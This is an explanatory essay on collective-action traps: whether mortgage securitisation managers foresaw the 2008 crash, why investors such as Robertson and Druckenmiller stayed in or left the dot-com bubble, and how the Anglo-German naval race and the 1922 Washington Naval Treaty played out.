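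The economists chose 400 people from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006. Most were middle managers, such as vice presidents and managing directors, at banks, mortgage lenders and investment firms. The economists traced each person's property dealings through public records and compared them with those of 400 stock analysts who did not cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not practise property law.

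The securitisation managers, if anything, bought more homes than the other two groups. In 2005, they made about 12 purchases of second or more expensive homes per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. The gap with the analysts remained after the economists adjusted for age and for already owning several homes, but the gap with the lawyers was not statistically reliable before or after the adjustment. From 2004 to 2006, the managers showed no tendency to sell their homes early. They sold somewhat more in 2007 and 2008, but this seems to have been mostly because some of them had lost their jobs.

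The managers also did worse with their property. Between 2000 and 2010, all three groups would have done better to keep the homes they started with, but the managers' trading cost them about 2.7 percentage points more than the analysts' did. People who sold mortgage securities did worse than those who bought them, and people at the firms that suffered most in the crisis, such as Lehman Brothers and Countrywide, did worse than people at firms that came through well. If the sellers had secretly known better than their customers, the results should have been the opposite.

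Fortune's *Even housing bears bought big homes before the crash* (2013) called the premise of the study "somewhat flimsy". Its example was a mansion belonging to the founder of Magnetar, a hedge fund whose strategy would make the most money if the mortgage market crashed. Rich people buy houses to live in, and may not care much about losing money on them. This is a fair objection to drawing conclusions from any one purchase, but it weakens the comparison between groups less, because analysts and lawyers also like big houses, and managers who expected a crash should have been more hesitant than they were.

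A bigger worry is that bonuses may explain the managers' home purchases. Among home buyers, the managers' average reported income rose by 37 per cent between the early 2000s and the boom, compared with 16 per cent for the analysts. Cheng and colleagues therefore checked whether the managers had spent cautiously relative to their incomes, and found no sign that they had. But they had income figures for only some purchases, and these probably understate what people in finance earned. They also couldn't see whether a manager had hedged in other ways, for example by betting against housebuilders' shares.

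These managers also weren't subprime borrowers, so their home purchases are weak evidence of what they thought of subprime loans. Even if bankers knew that loans were bad, they may not have expected a crash. While house prices rose, a borrower who couldn't keep up the payments could usually refinance. Steve Eisman, an investor who bet against mortgage securities, told the FCIC that the system worked as long as everyone could refinance. So a manager who agreed with Mozilo's complaints about loan quality in 2004 could still buy a second home the following year.

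Eisman thought the people on the other side of his bets were lunatics, but he said that "everyone really did believe that things were going to be okay." Joseph Cassano, who was involved with the AIG unit that sold the CDO protection, told investors on an August 2007 call that he could not see any reasonable scenario in which the company would lose a dollar on those deals, though he had a motive to reassure them. Cheng said in the Tuck School of Business' *What the Bankers Knew* that there was little evidence that the bankers in his study had foreseen the broad housing crash, and that the hype may have blinded them to the warning signs.

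This does not clear them of blame. As Cheng and colleagues point out, bad incentives can distort what people believe, and a manager whose pay depends on a boom has little reason to look for evidence that it will end. New Century's executives had such evidence and got rid of the people who produced it. But the property records weaken the claim that the industry as a whole saw the crash coming and that firms carried on only because their rivals would not stop. Prince asked regulators to rein in every bank's buyout lending because he could see that the terms were bad, whereas a mortgage trader buying a second home in 2005 would have had much less reason to ask for limits on mortgage lending.

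## What does it cost an investor to leave a bubble too early?

The mortgage managers who bought second homes in 2005 probably did not expect a crash, but some of the world's best-known investors expected one during the technology boom of the late 1990s. Julian Robertson, who ran the hedge fund firm Tiger Management, thought internet stocks were overpriced and refused to buy them. Stanley Druckenmiller, who managed the $8.2 billion Quantum Fund for George Soros, also thought they were overpriced but bought them anyway. By the end of April 2000, Robertson was liquidating his fund and Druckenmiller had resigned.

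A fund manager can lose clients by avoiding a bubble, even if he is right that it will burst. Suppose technology stocks make up a fifth of the market. They rise 15 per cent a quarter for a year, while all other shares stay flat, and then they halve. A manager who owns the whole market turns 100 into 115 by the end of the year and has 97.5 after the crash. A manager who owns no technology stocks has 100 throughout. He ends up ahead, but only after four quarterly reports that show him falling further behind. If his clients leave after the third, he gets no credit for avoiding the crash. This is career risk, the danger that a manager loses clients or a job for a judgement that is right but early.

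### Why employers and clients punish it

In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), Keynes argued that it makes no sense for an investor to pay 25 for an investment he believes is worth 30 if he also believes the market will price it at 20 in three months. Professionals therefore concentrate on guessing what other investors will soon think. Keynes compared this to musical chairs, which people can play with enthusiasm even though they all know that some of them will end up without a seat.

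Keynes thought that an investor who ignored short-term speculation and invested for the long run would need more money and could not safely borrow much. Such an investor would also attract the most criticism from the committees, boards and banks that control investment funds. They would call him rash if he succeeded and show little mercy if he failed in the short run, which was very likely. Keynes concluded that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". He offered no data for this, and it isn't obvious why sensible employers would behave so badly.

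*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) offers a reason why a manager might buy stocks despite evidence that they are overpriced. In its model, managers care what the labour market thinks of their ability. Suppose two managers decide in turn whether to buy technology stocks, and skilled managers tend to receive the same evidence while unskilled ones guess. The first manager buys, but the second has evidence that the stocks are overpriced. If she stays out, the disagreement suggests that at least one of them is unskilled. If she buys and both lose money, their employers may conclude that the same evidence misled two able people. She may therefore buy regardless of her own evidence, so nobody else learns what it was.

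Ottaviani and Sørensen's *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment* shows that managers in this model will usually herd even if the skilled ones do not receive similar evidence. The first manager's purchase is a reason to expect the stocks to rise, so an employer who judges managers by whether they turn out to be right will expect a good manager to have bought.

Managers may also copy each other without fearing for their jobs. In a survey of research on herding, Devenow and Welch (1996) distinguish managers who "hide in the herd" so that nobody can evaluate them from investors in a cascade, who infer from others' actions that those others must know something and set aside their own information. An investor in a cascade has changed her mind and would buy even if her job were safe, but from outside her behavior looks the same as that of an investor who buys out of fear.

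Clients can be harder to satisfy than employers, because they know less. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) describes two identical contracts to deliver German government bonds, one trading at DM240,000 in London and the other at DM245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader who buys in London and sells in Frankfurt puts down a deposit of DM6,500 and is certain to make DM5,000 when the prices meet. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to DM250,000, he must hand over DM5,000 in cash. He then needs more money just when the trade has become more attractive, and clients who don't understand the trade see only that he has lost some of their money.

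In their model, the money a fund manages in the next period is its current money multiplied by ax + 1 − a, where x is what each mark invested has become and a is how strongly clients react to that result. Suppose a fund puts all of its 100 million marks into a share priced at 100 that the manager correctly values at 120, and the price then falls to 90. If a is 1, the fund shrinks only by its loss, to 90 million, and grows to 120 million when the price reaches 120. If a is 3, clients withdraw another 20 million, and the remaining 70 million grows to only 93 million, so the fund ends up smaller than it started even though the manager was right about the share.

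Clients can reasonably leave a fund that loses money, because they can't tell whether its manager is unlucky or unskilled. But a manager who knows they may leave will make smaller bets against a wrong price from the start, so the price will stay wrong for longer.

### Why it can pay to stay

Impatient clients can explain why few managers bet against a bubble, but they don't fully explain why a manager would put a large part of his fund into stocks he expects to crash. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) explains this without assuming impatient clients or frightened managers.

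In the model, rational investors together have enough money to bring the price down. Enthusiasts who believe in a "new economy" keep buying, but they can absorb only so much selling before the price collapses. The rational investors discover at different times that the price has risen above the real value. None of them can burst the bubble alone, and none knows whether he found out earlier or later than the others.

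In a simplified example with invented numbers, a share starts at a price of 100, which is what it is worth. Its price then rises by 5 per cent a month while its value stays the same. The investors are twenty equal groups of many small funds, and each month one more group discovers that the share is overpriced. The price drops back to 100 at the end of the month in which the tenth group sells. No fund knows which group it is in, and cash earns nothing.

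Suppose every fund sells three months after it discovers the bubble. The first group sells in month 4 and the tenth in month 13, when the price has reached 189. The price then falls by 47 per cent in the crash.

A fund that has waited three months without seeing a crash knows only that it is in one of the first ten groups. If it waits another month, there is a one in ten chance that it is in the tenth group and loses 47 per cent, and a nine in ten chance that it gains another 5 per cent. The expected loss is 4.7 per cent and the expected gain is 4.5 per cent, so it sells. A month earlier, the chance of a crash was only one in eleven. The expected loss from waiting was then 4.3 per cent and the expected gain 4.5 per cent, so it was right to wait. (A wait of four months would also hold up, because the example moves in whole months.)

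By month 10, half of the funds knew that the price was too high. They could have ended the bubble by selling, but it grew for three more months. The crash caught the other half of the funds, including three groups that had already discovered that the price was too high and were waiting to sell.

Abreu and Brunnermeier's general rule is that an investor should stay in a bubble as long as h < (g − r)/β. The hazard rate, h, is the chance per unit of time that the bubble bursts, given that it has not burst yet. The price grows at rate g, a safe investment earns r, and β is the fraction of the price that would be lost in a crash. The investor should therefore stay while the expected loss from a crash, hβ, is less than the extra return from staying, g − r.

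The bubble lasts longer when more investors have to sell to burst it. If the example required eighteen groups to sell instead of ten, the crash would come after 39 months at the earliest, with the price at nearly seven times the real value. If all the funds made the discovery at the same moment, there would be no bubble, because each would try to sell just before the others. A minor news item that every fund sees on the same day can therefore have an outsized effect, because it may let them all sell together.

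Career risk lengthens the wait. Abreu and Brunnermeier note that a reputational penalty for being out of the market could be added to their model without changing its structure. Suppose that, in the example, each month out of a rising market costs a fund 1 per cent of the share price in lost business. The shortest sustainable wait then rises from three months to six, and the crash from 47 per cent to 54 per cent.

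A fund that rides a bubble makes money because its rivals are still in it, whereas Prince complained to the regulators that competition from his rivals had ruined the terms on his loans. The fund would not want an agreement that everyone sell tomorrow, because only about half of them could get out before the price fell. It could not truthfully tell its clients that rivals had forced it to stay, except to the extent that it stayed for fear of losing those clients.

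The model depends on the simplifying assumption that investors cannot detect one another's selling until it is large enough to cause the crash. In a real market, early sales would push the price down a little and warn the others. Abreu and Brunnermeier acknowledge this and expect their main results to hold in a more realistic model with noisy prices, though they do not fully work one out.

### What hedge funds did between 1998 and 2000

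Hedge funds are a good place to look for this behaviour because they employ skilled investors and can bet on falling as well as rising prices. In *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004) studied 53 hedge fund managers, using the quarterly lists of American shares that large investors must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. They defined technology stocks as the fifth of Nasdaq companies with the highest prices relative to sales. As a group, these stocks quadrupled in value in about two years, peaked in March 2000, and lost more than half of those gains by the end of that year.

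| Share of stock holdings in technology | Hedge funds | Whole market |
|---|---|---|
| June 1999 | 16% | 14% |
| September 1999 | 29% | 17% |
| March 2000 | 31% | 21% |

The funds bought heavily in the summer of 1999, and the technology stocks then almost doubled between the end of September and February. The filings don't show short positions, in which an investor borrows shares and sells them in the hope of buying them back for less. A fund could therefore have reported holding technology stocks while also betting against them. To check, Brunnermeier and Nagel compared the funds' monthly returns with those of technology stocks and of the whole market. They found that the funds had mostly used short positions to protect themselves against a fall in the whole market, and had kept their exposure to technology.

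As a group, the hedge funds did not get out before the crash. In March 2000 they were still more heavily invested in technology stocks than the market was, and they returned to the market's level only by the end of the year. They were better at timing individual stocks, which peaked at different times. On average, the funds owned 0.54 per cent of a technology company's shares one quarter before its price peaked and 0.40 per cent at the end of the quarter in which it peaked, and they kept selling afterwards. Their technology holdings beat comparable stocks by about 4.5 per cent a quarter, while their other holdings did no better than average.

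Brunnermeier and Nagel conclude that the managers knew technology stocks were overvalued and traded accordingly. The managers' trades fit that explanation better than enthusiasm, since an enthusiast would have had no reason to sell each stock near its peak. But twelve quarters is a short record, and luck alone would produce a result like the 4.5 per cent somewhat more than one time in twenty. The managers might also have been good at picking technology stocks without having a view on whether the sector was overpriced.

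The hedge funds could not have stopped the boom by selling. The managers in the study held about 0.3 per cent of American shares, and even the largest hedge funds rarely had more than $20 billion in capital, when Nasdaq stocks were worth more than $5 trillion. Larger institutions behaved similarly, though. *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (2011) found that hedge funds were the most aggressive buyers between 1997 and March 2000, but mutual funds and independent investment advisers put in the most money. When prices turned, institutions of all kinds sold, while individuals, particularly customers of discount brokers, bought faster than before. Much of the cost of riding the bubble therefore probably fell on non-professional investors.

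### Young managers

Career risk should matter most to managers who have not yet made a reputation. *Hedge Funds Signaling and Optimal Lockup*, which builds on *The Limits of Arbitrage*, uses a model to estimate that the average manager opening a new hedge fund gives up returns of 1.46 percentage points a year to build a reputation. Among those who survive the first year, the figure falls to 0.8 points. These estimates depend on the model, but they give a rough idea of the size of the problem in ordinary times, without a bubble.

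Young managers' inexperience also seems to have mattered during the technology boom. Greenwood and Nagel's *Inexperienced Investors and Bubbles* found that, after allowing for fund style, younger mutual fund managers were more heavily invested in technology near the peak than older ones. Unlike the older managers, they bought technology stocks as prices rose and sold as prices fell. If they had mainly been afraid of standing out, they should have stayed close to the benchmark for their style, but they held much more technology than it did. Greenwood and Nagel suspect that inexperience explains this, which would mean that many of these managers, like the people who sold mortgage securities, bought because they believed in the boom.

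### Robertson and Druckenmiller

In 1998 Tiger and Soros's firm had similar, modest holdings of technology stocks, and similar amounts of money flowed in and out of their main funds. In 1999 Tiger sold almost all its technology stocks. Druckenmiller, of Soros's firm, had also been pessimistic, and said afterwards that the firm had called the end of the internet bubble too early that spring. In the third quarter the firm raised the technology share of its American stock holdings from less than 20 per cent to about 60 per cent.

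Clients responded as Shleifer and Vishny would have predicted. New money came into Quantum while technology stocks climbed. So many clients wanted to leave Tiger that in October 1999 Robertson lengthened the wait for withdrawals from three months to six. Clients still withdrew about a quarter of the assets of Jaguar, the offshore version of his main fund, in the last three months of the year, according to Brunnermeier and Nagel. Robertson announced the liquidation in March 2000, just as technology stocks began to fall.

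Druckenmiller lasted only a few weeks longer. Quantum was still heavily invested in technology stocks when they fell, and he resigned in April. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said. An analyst who had dealt with both men told the New York Times that both had called the boom irrational, but Robertson had refused to play and Druckenmiller had played. The analyst said of each man that "they carried him out feet first."

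The joke makes the two outcomes sound more equal than they were. Quantum's clients had shared in the last part of the boom, and Soros's firm carried on, while Tiger's main business closed. In the example of the twenty groups, Druckenmiller is like the funds that knew about the bubble but waited too long to sell, a risk that a rational investor might accept. Robertson did not take that risk, and he lost his fund even though he was right about technology stocks.

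But Tiger is an imperfect example of career risk, because it was losing money, while a manager who merely avoids technology stocks makes less than his rivals. Some of the losses may have come from betting against technology, since Brunnermeier and Nagel find signs of a small short position in Jaguar's returns from January 1999 to March 2000. The rest must have come from other investments. Clients who left in late 1999 were therefore reacting to real losses as well as missed gains, and it is impossible to know how many would have stayed if Robertson had only missed the gains.

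### Who was left to collect

Omega Advisors, another of the five largest managers in the study, also kept its technology holdings low, more like Tiger than Soros. Brunnermeier and Nagel had complete records of clients' money only for Tiger's Jaguar fund and Soros's Quantum fund, so they could not tell whether Omega's clients were more patient than Tiger's. Comparing one famous failure with one famous survivor can't establish how often clients punish a cautious manager.

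Specialist short sellers came closest to profiting from their pessimism. They had a large bet against technology stocks by March 2000 and did well when the stocks fell. But they had started to single out technology only after July 1999. A short seller who had begun at the start of 1998 would have seen the stocks quadruple before they fell. Such specialists were also rare, and one database of 746 hedge funds included just 12 of them in December 1998.

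Studies of investors who left early are prone to survivorship bias. Funds that close often disappear from the records, so a researcher who starts with the funds that exist today will find that the cautious ones did well, because the other cautious funds have closed. Brunnermeier and Nagel avoided this by choosing managers from lists published before 1998. Stories about individual investors have the same bias, because people remember those who stayed out of a boom and were still in business when the crash proved them right.

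People also remember booms that ended badly more than booms that turned out to be justified. An investor who stays out of a justified boom has made a mistake, and people don't write about him as courageous. A manager who thinks prices are too high can't know which kind of boom he is in, and neither can his clients.

That was still true in July 2007, when Prince said that Citigroup was dancing. Naked Capitalism wrote that week that anyone who pulled back early "looks like a moron" and would drop down the rankings. It reported that one manager called the result "the fully invested bear", meaning an investor who expects prices to fall but stays in the market. Time's writer thought bankers would be crazy to give up their fees for the one, two or three years that the boom might still last, but also wondered whether people were too eager to call it a bubble. Moody's had just reported that defaults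 on risky corporate debt were at their lowest since 1995. A banker could truthfully have cited that figure as a reason to keep lending, but a few weeks later investors stopped buying the banks' loans.

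## Why did Britain and Germany keep building battleships?

Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, thought Britain would risk its independence if it dropped out of the naval race with Germany. On 29 March 1909 he told the House of Commons that the great powers of Europe were spending about half their revenue on preparations to kill each other. If the spending kept growing at its recent rate, he said, it would sooner or later "submerge" civilisation. But he also said that Britain would do no good at all by giving up the competition alone (Hansard, 1909).

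Grey publicly described the danger he saw during the race. But he was defending the government against a motion of censure for building too few ships, and he needed the support of Liberals who wanted to spend less. Both audiences gave him a reason to insist that Britain couldn't stop alone. However, his government had cut its building programme three years earlier, which provides some evidence of what restraint achieved.

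### Tirpitz's plan

In June 1897 Admiral Alfred Tirpitz, who was about to take over the German Imperial Navy Office, wrote that England was Germany's most dangerous enemy at sea. With the navy laws of 1898 and 1900, Germany set out to build a battle fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's, according to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015). Tirpitz's "risk theory" was that Britain would make concessions rather than fight Germany, because it would lose so many ships in a war that its other rivals could take advantage. He did not expect the German fleet to defeat the Royal Navy.

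According to the naval historian Matthew Seligmann's *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage* (2016), Tirpitz calculated that if Germany had 60 battleships, Britain would need at least 90 to be certain of winning, and he believed it could neither pay for 90 nor find the crews. He also expected to build cheaply. Seligmann's *The Anglo-German Naval Race, 1898–1914* (2016) explains that German battleships only had to fight in the North Sea, so they could do without long range and comfortable quarters. Tirpitz also accepted smaller guns and relied heavily on conscripts, many of whom left just as they had learned the job.

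Admiral Sir John Fisher, who became the professional head of the Royal Navy in 1904, refused to compete on numbers alone. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a fast battleship whose main guns were all of one large calibre. It outclassed every other capital ship (the battleships and large cruisers by which navies measured their strength). It also made older battleships less valuable, and Britain had the most of them. Fisher accepted the loss because British yards could replace ships faster than foreign yards could. The navy then made almost every new class bigger than the last, which raised costs on both sides.

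| | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a battleship before *Dreadnought* | £1.5 million | 24 million marks |
| Cost of the most expensive type by 1914 | £3.0 million | 50 million marks (projected) |
| Naval budget, 1904–5 (Britain) and 1905 (Germany) | £36.8 million | 233 million marks |
| Naval budget, 1913–14 (Britain) and 1914 (Germany) | £48.7 million | 479 million marks |

A pound was worth about 20 marks, so Germany was still spending only half as much as Britain on its navy in 1914. But Germany's naval budget had doubled in nine years, while Britain's had grown by a third. Fisher had hoped for this, and was raising the cost of the race partly because he thought Britain could afford it better. That makes it hard to describe Britain as only reacting to Germany.

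### Four ships a year become two

Britain began four ships of the new kind in 1905–6, and the Admiralty planned to begin four more the next year. In July 1906 the Liberal government of Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman reduced the plan. According to a March 1907 newspaper article in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, Britain would begin three ships in 1906–7 and two in 1907–8, or three in the second year if the coming peace conference at The Hague failed to limit armaments.

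The conference did fail, resolving only that governments should study the subject seriously. Stevenson (2016) writes in *Before 1914* that the British wanted to freeze building at a point that favoured them, or at least to have Germany blamed for the next round. The German chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, refused to discuss disarmament at the conference. In May 1907 an MP asked whether the British government would now go ahead with the third ship (Hansard 1907), and it did. In 1908 the Reichstag, the German parliament, raised building from three large ships a year to four for the next four years. The table shows how many large armoured ships each country planned to begin.

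| Year of programme | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1906–7 | 3 | 3 |
| 1907–8 | 3 | 3 |
| 1908–9 | 2 | 4 |
| 1909–10 | 8 | 4 |

Britain halved its building rate between 1905 and 1908, and Germany built more. This is only weak evidence that unilateral restraint fails, because Britain kept an enormous lead in older ships and its government already wanted to save money to spend on social programmes.

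It is also unclear how far Britain had Germany in mind when it made the cut. Revisionist historians, including Nicholas Lambert, have argued that France and Russia worried the Admiralty more. Seligmann describes them as arguing that the Admiralty used public alarm about Germany to get money from the Treasury. He rejects this argument, pointing out that Japan had destroyed most of the Russian navy by 1905 and that all 32 of the new battleships Britain had ordered by August 1914 were meant to face Germany. But where the ships were stationed in 1914 can't settle what the Admiralty feared in 1906. 1914-1918-online takes a middle position, that other threats drove British building until well after 1906 and Germany became a primary concern only from about 1908. If so, Britain may have cut its programme because France and Russia had become weaker, and Germany had little reason to treat the cut as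 an offer.

Meanwhile, the Admiralty opposed the kind of limit that Germany wanted. Before the Hague conference, Fisher had his director of intelligence write a fifteen-page paper against limiting the size of ships. It noted that German harbours were shallow, so bigger ships would force Germany to pay for dredging as well. In February 1908 Tirpitz asked through a private channel whether Britain would limit the size of ships and guns. Fisher replied, "Tell him I'll see him d—d first". Each side offered to limit the part of the race in which the other hoped to gain.

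Britain lost little by reducing its programmes. If it had begun four ships a year from 1905–6, it would have begun 20 by the end of the 1909–10 programme. It still reached 20 by ordering eight in the final year. Britain could wait and catch up because it finished a ship in about two years, while Germany expected its next ships to take at least three. A navy with slower yards would have taken a bigger risk by holding back.

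### Eight ships in one year

In autumn 1908 the British learned that Germany had promised contracts for two of the next year's ships before the Reichstag had voted the money. One shipbuilder had asked for an early order to avoid laying off workers in Danzig, but the Admiralty feared a secret plan to build faster. By one estimate, Germany could have thirteen dreadnoughts, as people now called the new ships, in August 1911. The Spectator (1909) described a fear that it might have seventeen by April 1912.

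German officials told Grey that they would not have thirteen dreadnoughts ready until the end of 1912. He said he accepted this in good faith, but that it was a statement of intention Germany was free to change. Germany could also stockpile guns and turrets without breaking its word. Where information was lacking, the British government would give "the benefit of the doubt on the side of national safety", so uncertainty about what Germany was doing became a reason to build.

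The government asked Parliament for four ships and the power to order four more. The Conservatives wanted a commitment to all eight, under the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", and all eight went ahead. David Lloyd George, the chancellor of the exchequer, raised taxes to help pay for them. Tirpitz had assumed that Britain could not afford to keep up, and that year it became obvious that he was wrong. Many Germans feared that the Royal Navy would destroy their fleet in harbour without warning, as it had dealt with the Danish fleet at Copenhagen in 1807. Grey called this fear a "most wild apprehension", but thought that increases in British naval spending encouraged it, as the security dilemma would predict.

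Grey suggested that the two admiralties exchange information about their spending and the progress of their ships. Keefer argues in *Great Britain and naval arms control* that verification was practical, because battleships took years to build and naval attachés could inspect them. Attachés could count hulls more easily than contracts or stored gun turrets, so Grey's exchange would still have been useful. But Grey did not think better information would be enough. Any agreement would have to leave Britain superior, and a German government that signed one would have to explain to its public why it was helping Britain stay ahead.

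### Neutrality and naval holidays

In February 1912 Richard Haldane, the British war secretary, went to Berlin to look for a settlement. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, would accept British superiority at sea if Britain promised to stay neutral in any war in which Germany could not be called the aggressor. Britain would promise only not to attack Germany without provocation. It already had the superiority Bethmann Hollweg was offering to recognise, and a promise of neutrality might have obliged it to stand aside while Germany defeated France. Tirpitz, who could block any naval agreement, did not want one on these terms either.

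Germany was also about to amend its navy law again. The 1912 amendment added few battleships but 15,000 officers and men, enough to keep about four-fifths of the fleet ready for war all year. Winston Churchill, who had become First Lord of the Admiralty in 1911, was preparing to cut the naval budget but dropped the cuts when he saw the amendment. When Germany failed to find enough trained crew and had three fewer ships in full commission than he expected, he scaled back his planned increases to match. This is better evidence than Grey's speech that Germany was driving British policy, at least by then, because Churchill was willing to spend less when Germany did less.

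In 1912 and 1913 Churchill proposed a "naval holiday", a year in which neither Britain nor Germany would begin a capital ship. This would have preserved Britain's lead and saved it money. Stevenson notes that the 1913 proposal did not suit Germany, France or Russia, and it came to nothing. 1914-1918-online dismisses the talk of holidays as propaganda, and adds that shipbuilders and their political allies in both countries had much to lose from any real reduction.

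### The money moves to the army

The race slackened after 1912 without an agreement. A crisis over Morocco in 1911 had drawn the German government's attention to weaknesses in its army, and money now went to the army instead. Germany cut the number of capital ships it began each year from four to two. Tirpitz wanted to speed up again in 1913, but the chancellor and the treasury stopped him. In 1914 Kurt Riezler, an adviser to Bethmann Hollweg, wrote that the English would always be able to build twice as many ships as Germany. The two governments were by then tacitly settling for about three British capital ships to every two German ones. Including ships under construction, Britain entered the war with 45 capital ships and Germany with 26.

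This was slightly below the ratio Tirpitz had originally wanted, but it had not won Germany the concessions he expected. Britain had improved its relations with France and Russia between 1904 and 1907, which undermined his theory that Britain would be afraid to lose ships because of its other rivals.

Expensive races do not reliably end for lack of money, and running out of money helps only if it happens before the disaster. Shortage of money slowed Germany's naval building, but Britain's naval budget was still rising, and Germany put its money into a land race against France and Russia that was getting more expensive when the war began. Financial strain did more to restrain Argentina and Chile. In 1902, when both were feeling it, Britain mediated an agreement under which they froze orders for capital ships and reduced their fleets. Stevenson suggests that this may be easier for countries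 that have to buy their best weapons abroad in foreign currency, and adds that the rivalry soon revived.

Historians still disagree about how much the naval race contributed to the outbreak of war in 1914. 1914-1918-online says that the race did not cause the decision for war, because Britain had already won it and diplomats had learned to set it aside. But the race left both countries distrustful, and losing it added to the German elite's panic about the country's future as a world power, which made them readier to gamble in July 1914. Seligmann gives the race more weight, describing a competition that poisoned relations and culminated in war. He also agrees with an earlier historian, Paul Kennedy, that Germany had no prospect of overtaking Britain and that the race should never have taken place. The race was easing when war came, which counts against the simplest version of the argument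 that it led to war.

### Was it a prisoner's dilemma?

Britain would have welcomed a joint halt to battleship building in 1907, because it would have kept its lead and saved money. A halt would have left Tirpitz with a fleet too small to put pressure on anyone. Maurer (1997), in *Arms Control and the Anglo-German Naval Race before World War I*, describes a conflict of aims in which British leaders wanted to remove the naval threat and Germany wanted a powerful fleet. For Germany, at least while Tirpitz had his way, the situation was closer to what Oye calls Deadlock.

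By 1908 Bülow had doubts about the fleet, which he could see was straining the budget and isolating Germany. Tirpitz answered that the country had already invested too much to stop, an argument that would have applied just as well if Britain had stopped building.

The only gains the two countries could share were saving money and reducing the fear of war. Fleets of 60 and 40 ships have the same ratio as fleets of 30 and 20 but cost twice as much, so governments that accept a ratio of three to two can both benefit from building less. If one of them insists on parity, they cannot reach an agreement. The opposition speaker who followed Grey in 1909 likewise said there was no hope of limiting armaments until the two countries had agreed on the proportion between them.

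That had begun to change by 1912. Maurer (1992), in *The Anglo-German Naval Rivalry and Informal Arms Control, 1912-1914*, argues that the race now resembled a prisoner's dilemma, because leaders in both countries had concluded that they benefited from mutual restraint. He gives much of the credit to Churchill, who used a form of tit-for-tat, responding to German restraint or building in kind. Churchill's response to the German crew shortage fits that strategy. But Germany needed the money for its army and might have built two ships a year whatever Churchill did, so its restraint may not have been a response to Britain.

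Grey was probably right that Britain could not have given up the race alone. He argued that a German fleet stronger than Britain's, combined with the German army, would threaten Britain's existence, while no British fleet could threaten Germany's independence because the British army was too small. By that reasoning, Germany could have stopped alone. Grey understated what a navy can do, since British planners were working on a blockade of Germany, but a few more battleships were unlikely to protect Germany from a blockade. Germany did slow down from 1912, while Britain went on building about twice as many ships, and the surprise attack that Germans had feared did not come. The leading naval powers signed an agreement on ratios in 1922, when Germany no longer had a battle fleet to bargain with.

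## How did the Washington Naval Treaty stop a race, and why did it lapse?

After Germany's defeat, Britain, the United States and Japan had the three remaining large navies, and all three were still building ships. In 1916 the United States had adopted a programme of ten battleships and six battle cruisers. Battle cruisers carried battleship guns but had less armour so that they could go faster. By November 1921 the United States had finished one of the sixteen ships and spent more than $330 million on the other fifteen. These figures come from *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921), which contains the speeches and proposal that President Warren Harding and his secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, presented at the opening of a conference in Washington that month.

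Japan was aiming for an "eight-eight" fleet of eight battleships and eight armoured cruisers, all less than eight years old. Its naval budget grew almost fivefold between 1917 and 1921, as Costlow (2022) notes in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*. Britain had four enormous Hood-class ships under way to keep its place, according to Goldstein and Maurer (1994) in *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*. But the Royal Navy could only have come third if the race had gone on, according to 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021).

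None of the three governments wanted to pay for this. *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023) describes the politics in all three countries. The British economy shrank by 9.7 per cent in 1921, and the popular newspapers attacked warship building as waste. In the United States, Senator William Borah championed a resolution calling on the president to invite Britain and Japan to talks on cutting naval spending. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the Japanese navy minister and the architect of the eight-eight plan, said there was no chance of building it and that he wanted to scrap it "when given a chance".

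Yet well-placed people expected the talks to fail. Henry Cabot Lodge, the powerful senator who helped plan the conference, did not believe Britain or Japan would accept the American proposal. David Lloyd George, by then the British prime minister, did not want to cross the Atlantic for nothing. The situation was closer to a stag hunt than the race with Germany had been while Tirpitz got his way, because each government wanted to stop but doubted that the others would.

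### Hughes's offer

On 12 November 1921 Hughes surprised the delegates by proposing that the American, British and Japanese navies build no capital ships for ten years and scrap 66 that they had already built or begun. Britain would keep 22, the United States 18 and Japan 10 (The Spectator, 1921). Hughes began with the American ships to be scrapped, including all fifteen unfinished ones, and the written proposal named ships that Britain and Japan would give up in return.

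Hughes offered to scrap American ships only if the other powers accepted the plan, telling the delegates that "no one of the naval Powers should be expected to make these sacrifices alone". A month earlier, Harding had told a friendly journalist, off the record, that he would talk sweetly to the other powers at first, but "if it's a race, then the United States is going to go to it". Maurer and Maurer point out that a refusal by the other powers would have helped Harding get the money for a race from Congress.

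The proposal's detail mattered as much as its condition. The peace conferences at The Hague before the war had produced only resolutions, which required no government to give anything up. A list of ships showed governments and newspaper readers what each country would lose. Ernest May, a historian who wrote the foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's book, says the proposal and its instant popularity left the admirals at the conference powerless. Admirals had more say in later talks, and he thinks this contributed to the slow progress.

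### The terms

The five powers, now including France and Italy, signed the treaty on 6 February 1922. Its text appears in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), from *Foreign Relations of the United States*, a series of American diplomatic papers.

| | United States | Britain | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships kept at first | 18 | 22 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ceiling for capital ships (tons) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
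| Ceiling for aircraft carriers (tons) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |

The treaty limited new capital ships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns and, with a few exceptions, barred the powers from starting any until November 1931. France and Italy could each start some new tonnage in 1927 and 1929. The other exceptions came from a dispute over the battleship *Mutsu*, which Japan said it had finished and Hughes's experts said it had not. Japan kept the ship, and in compensation the United States completed two more battleships and scrapped two old ones, while Britain could build two new ones but had to scrap four.

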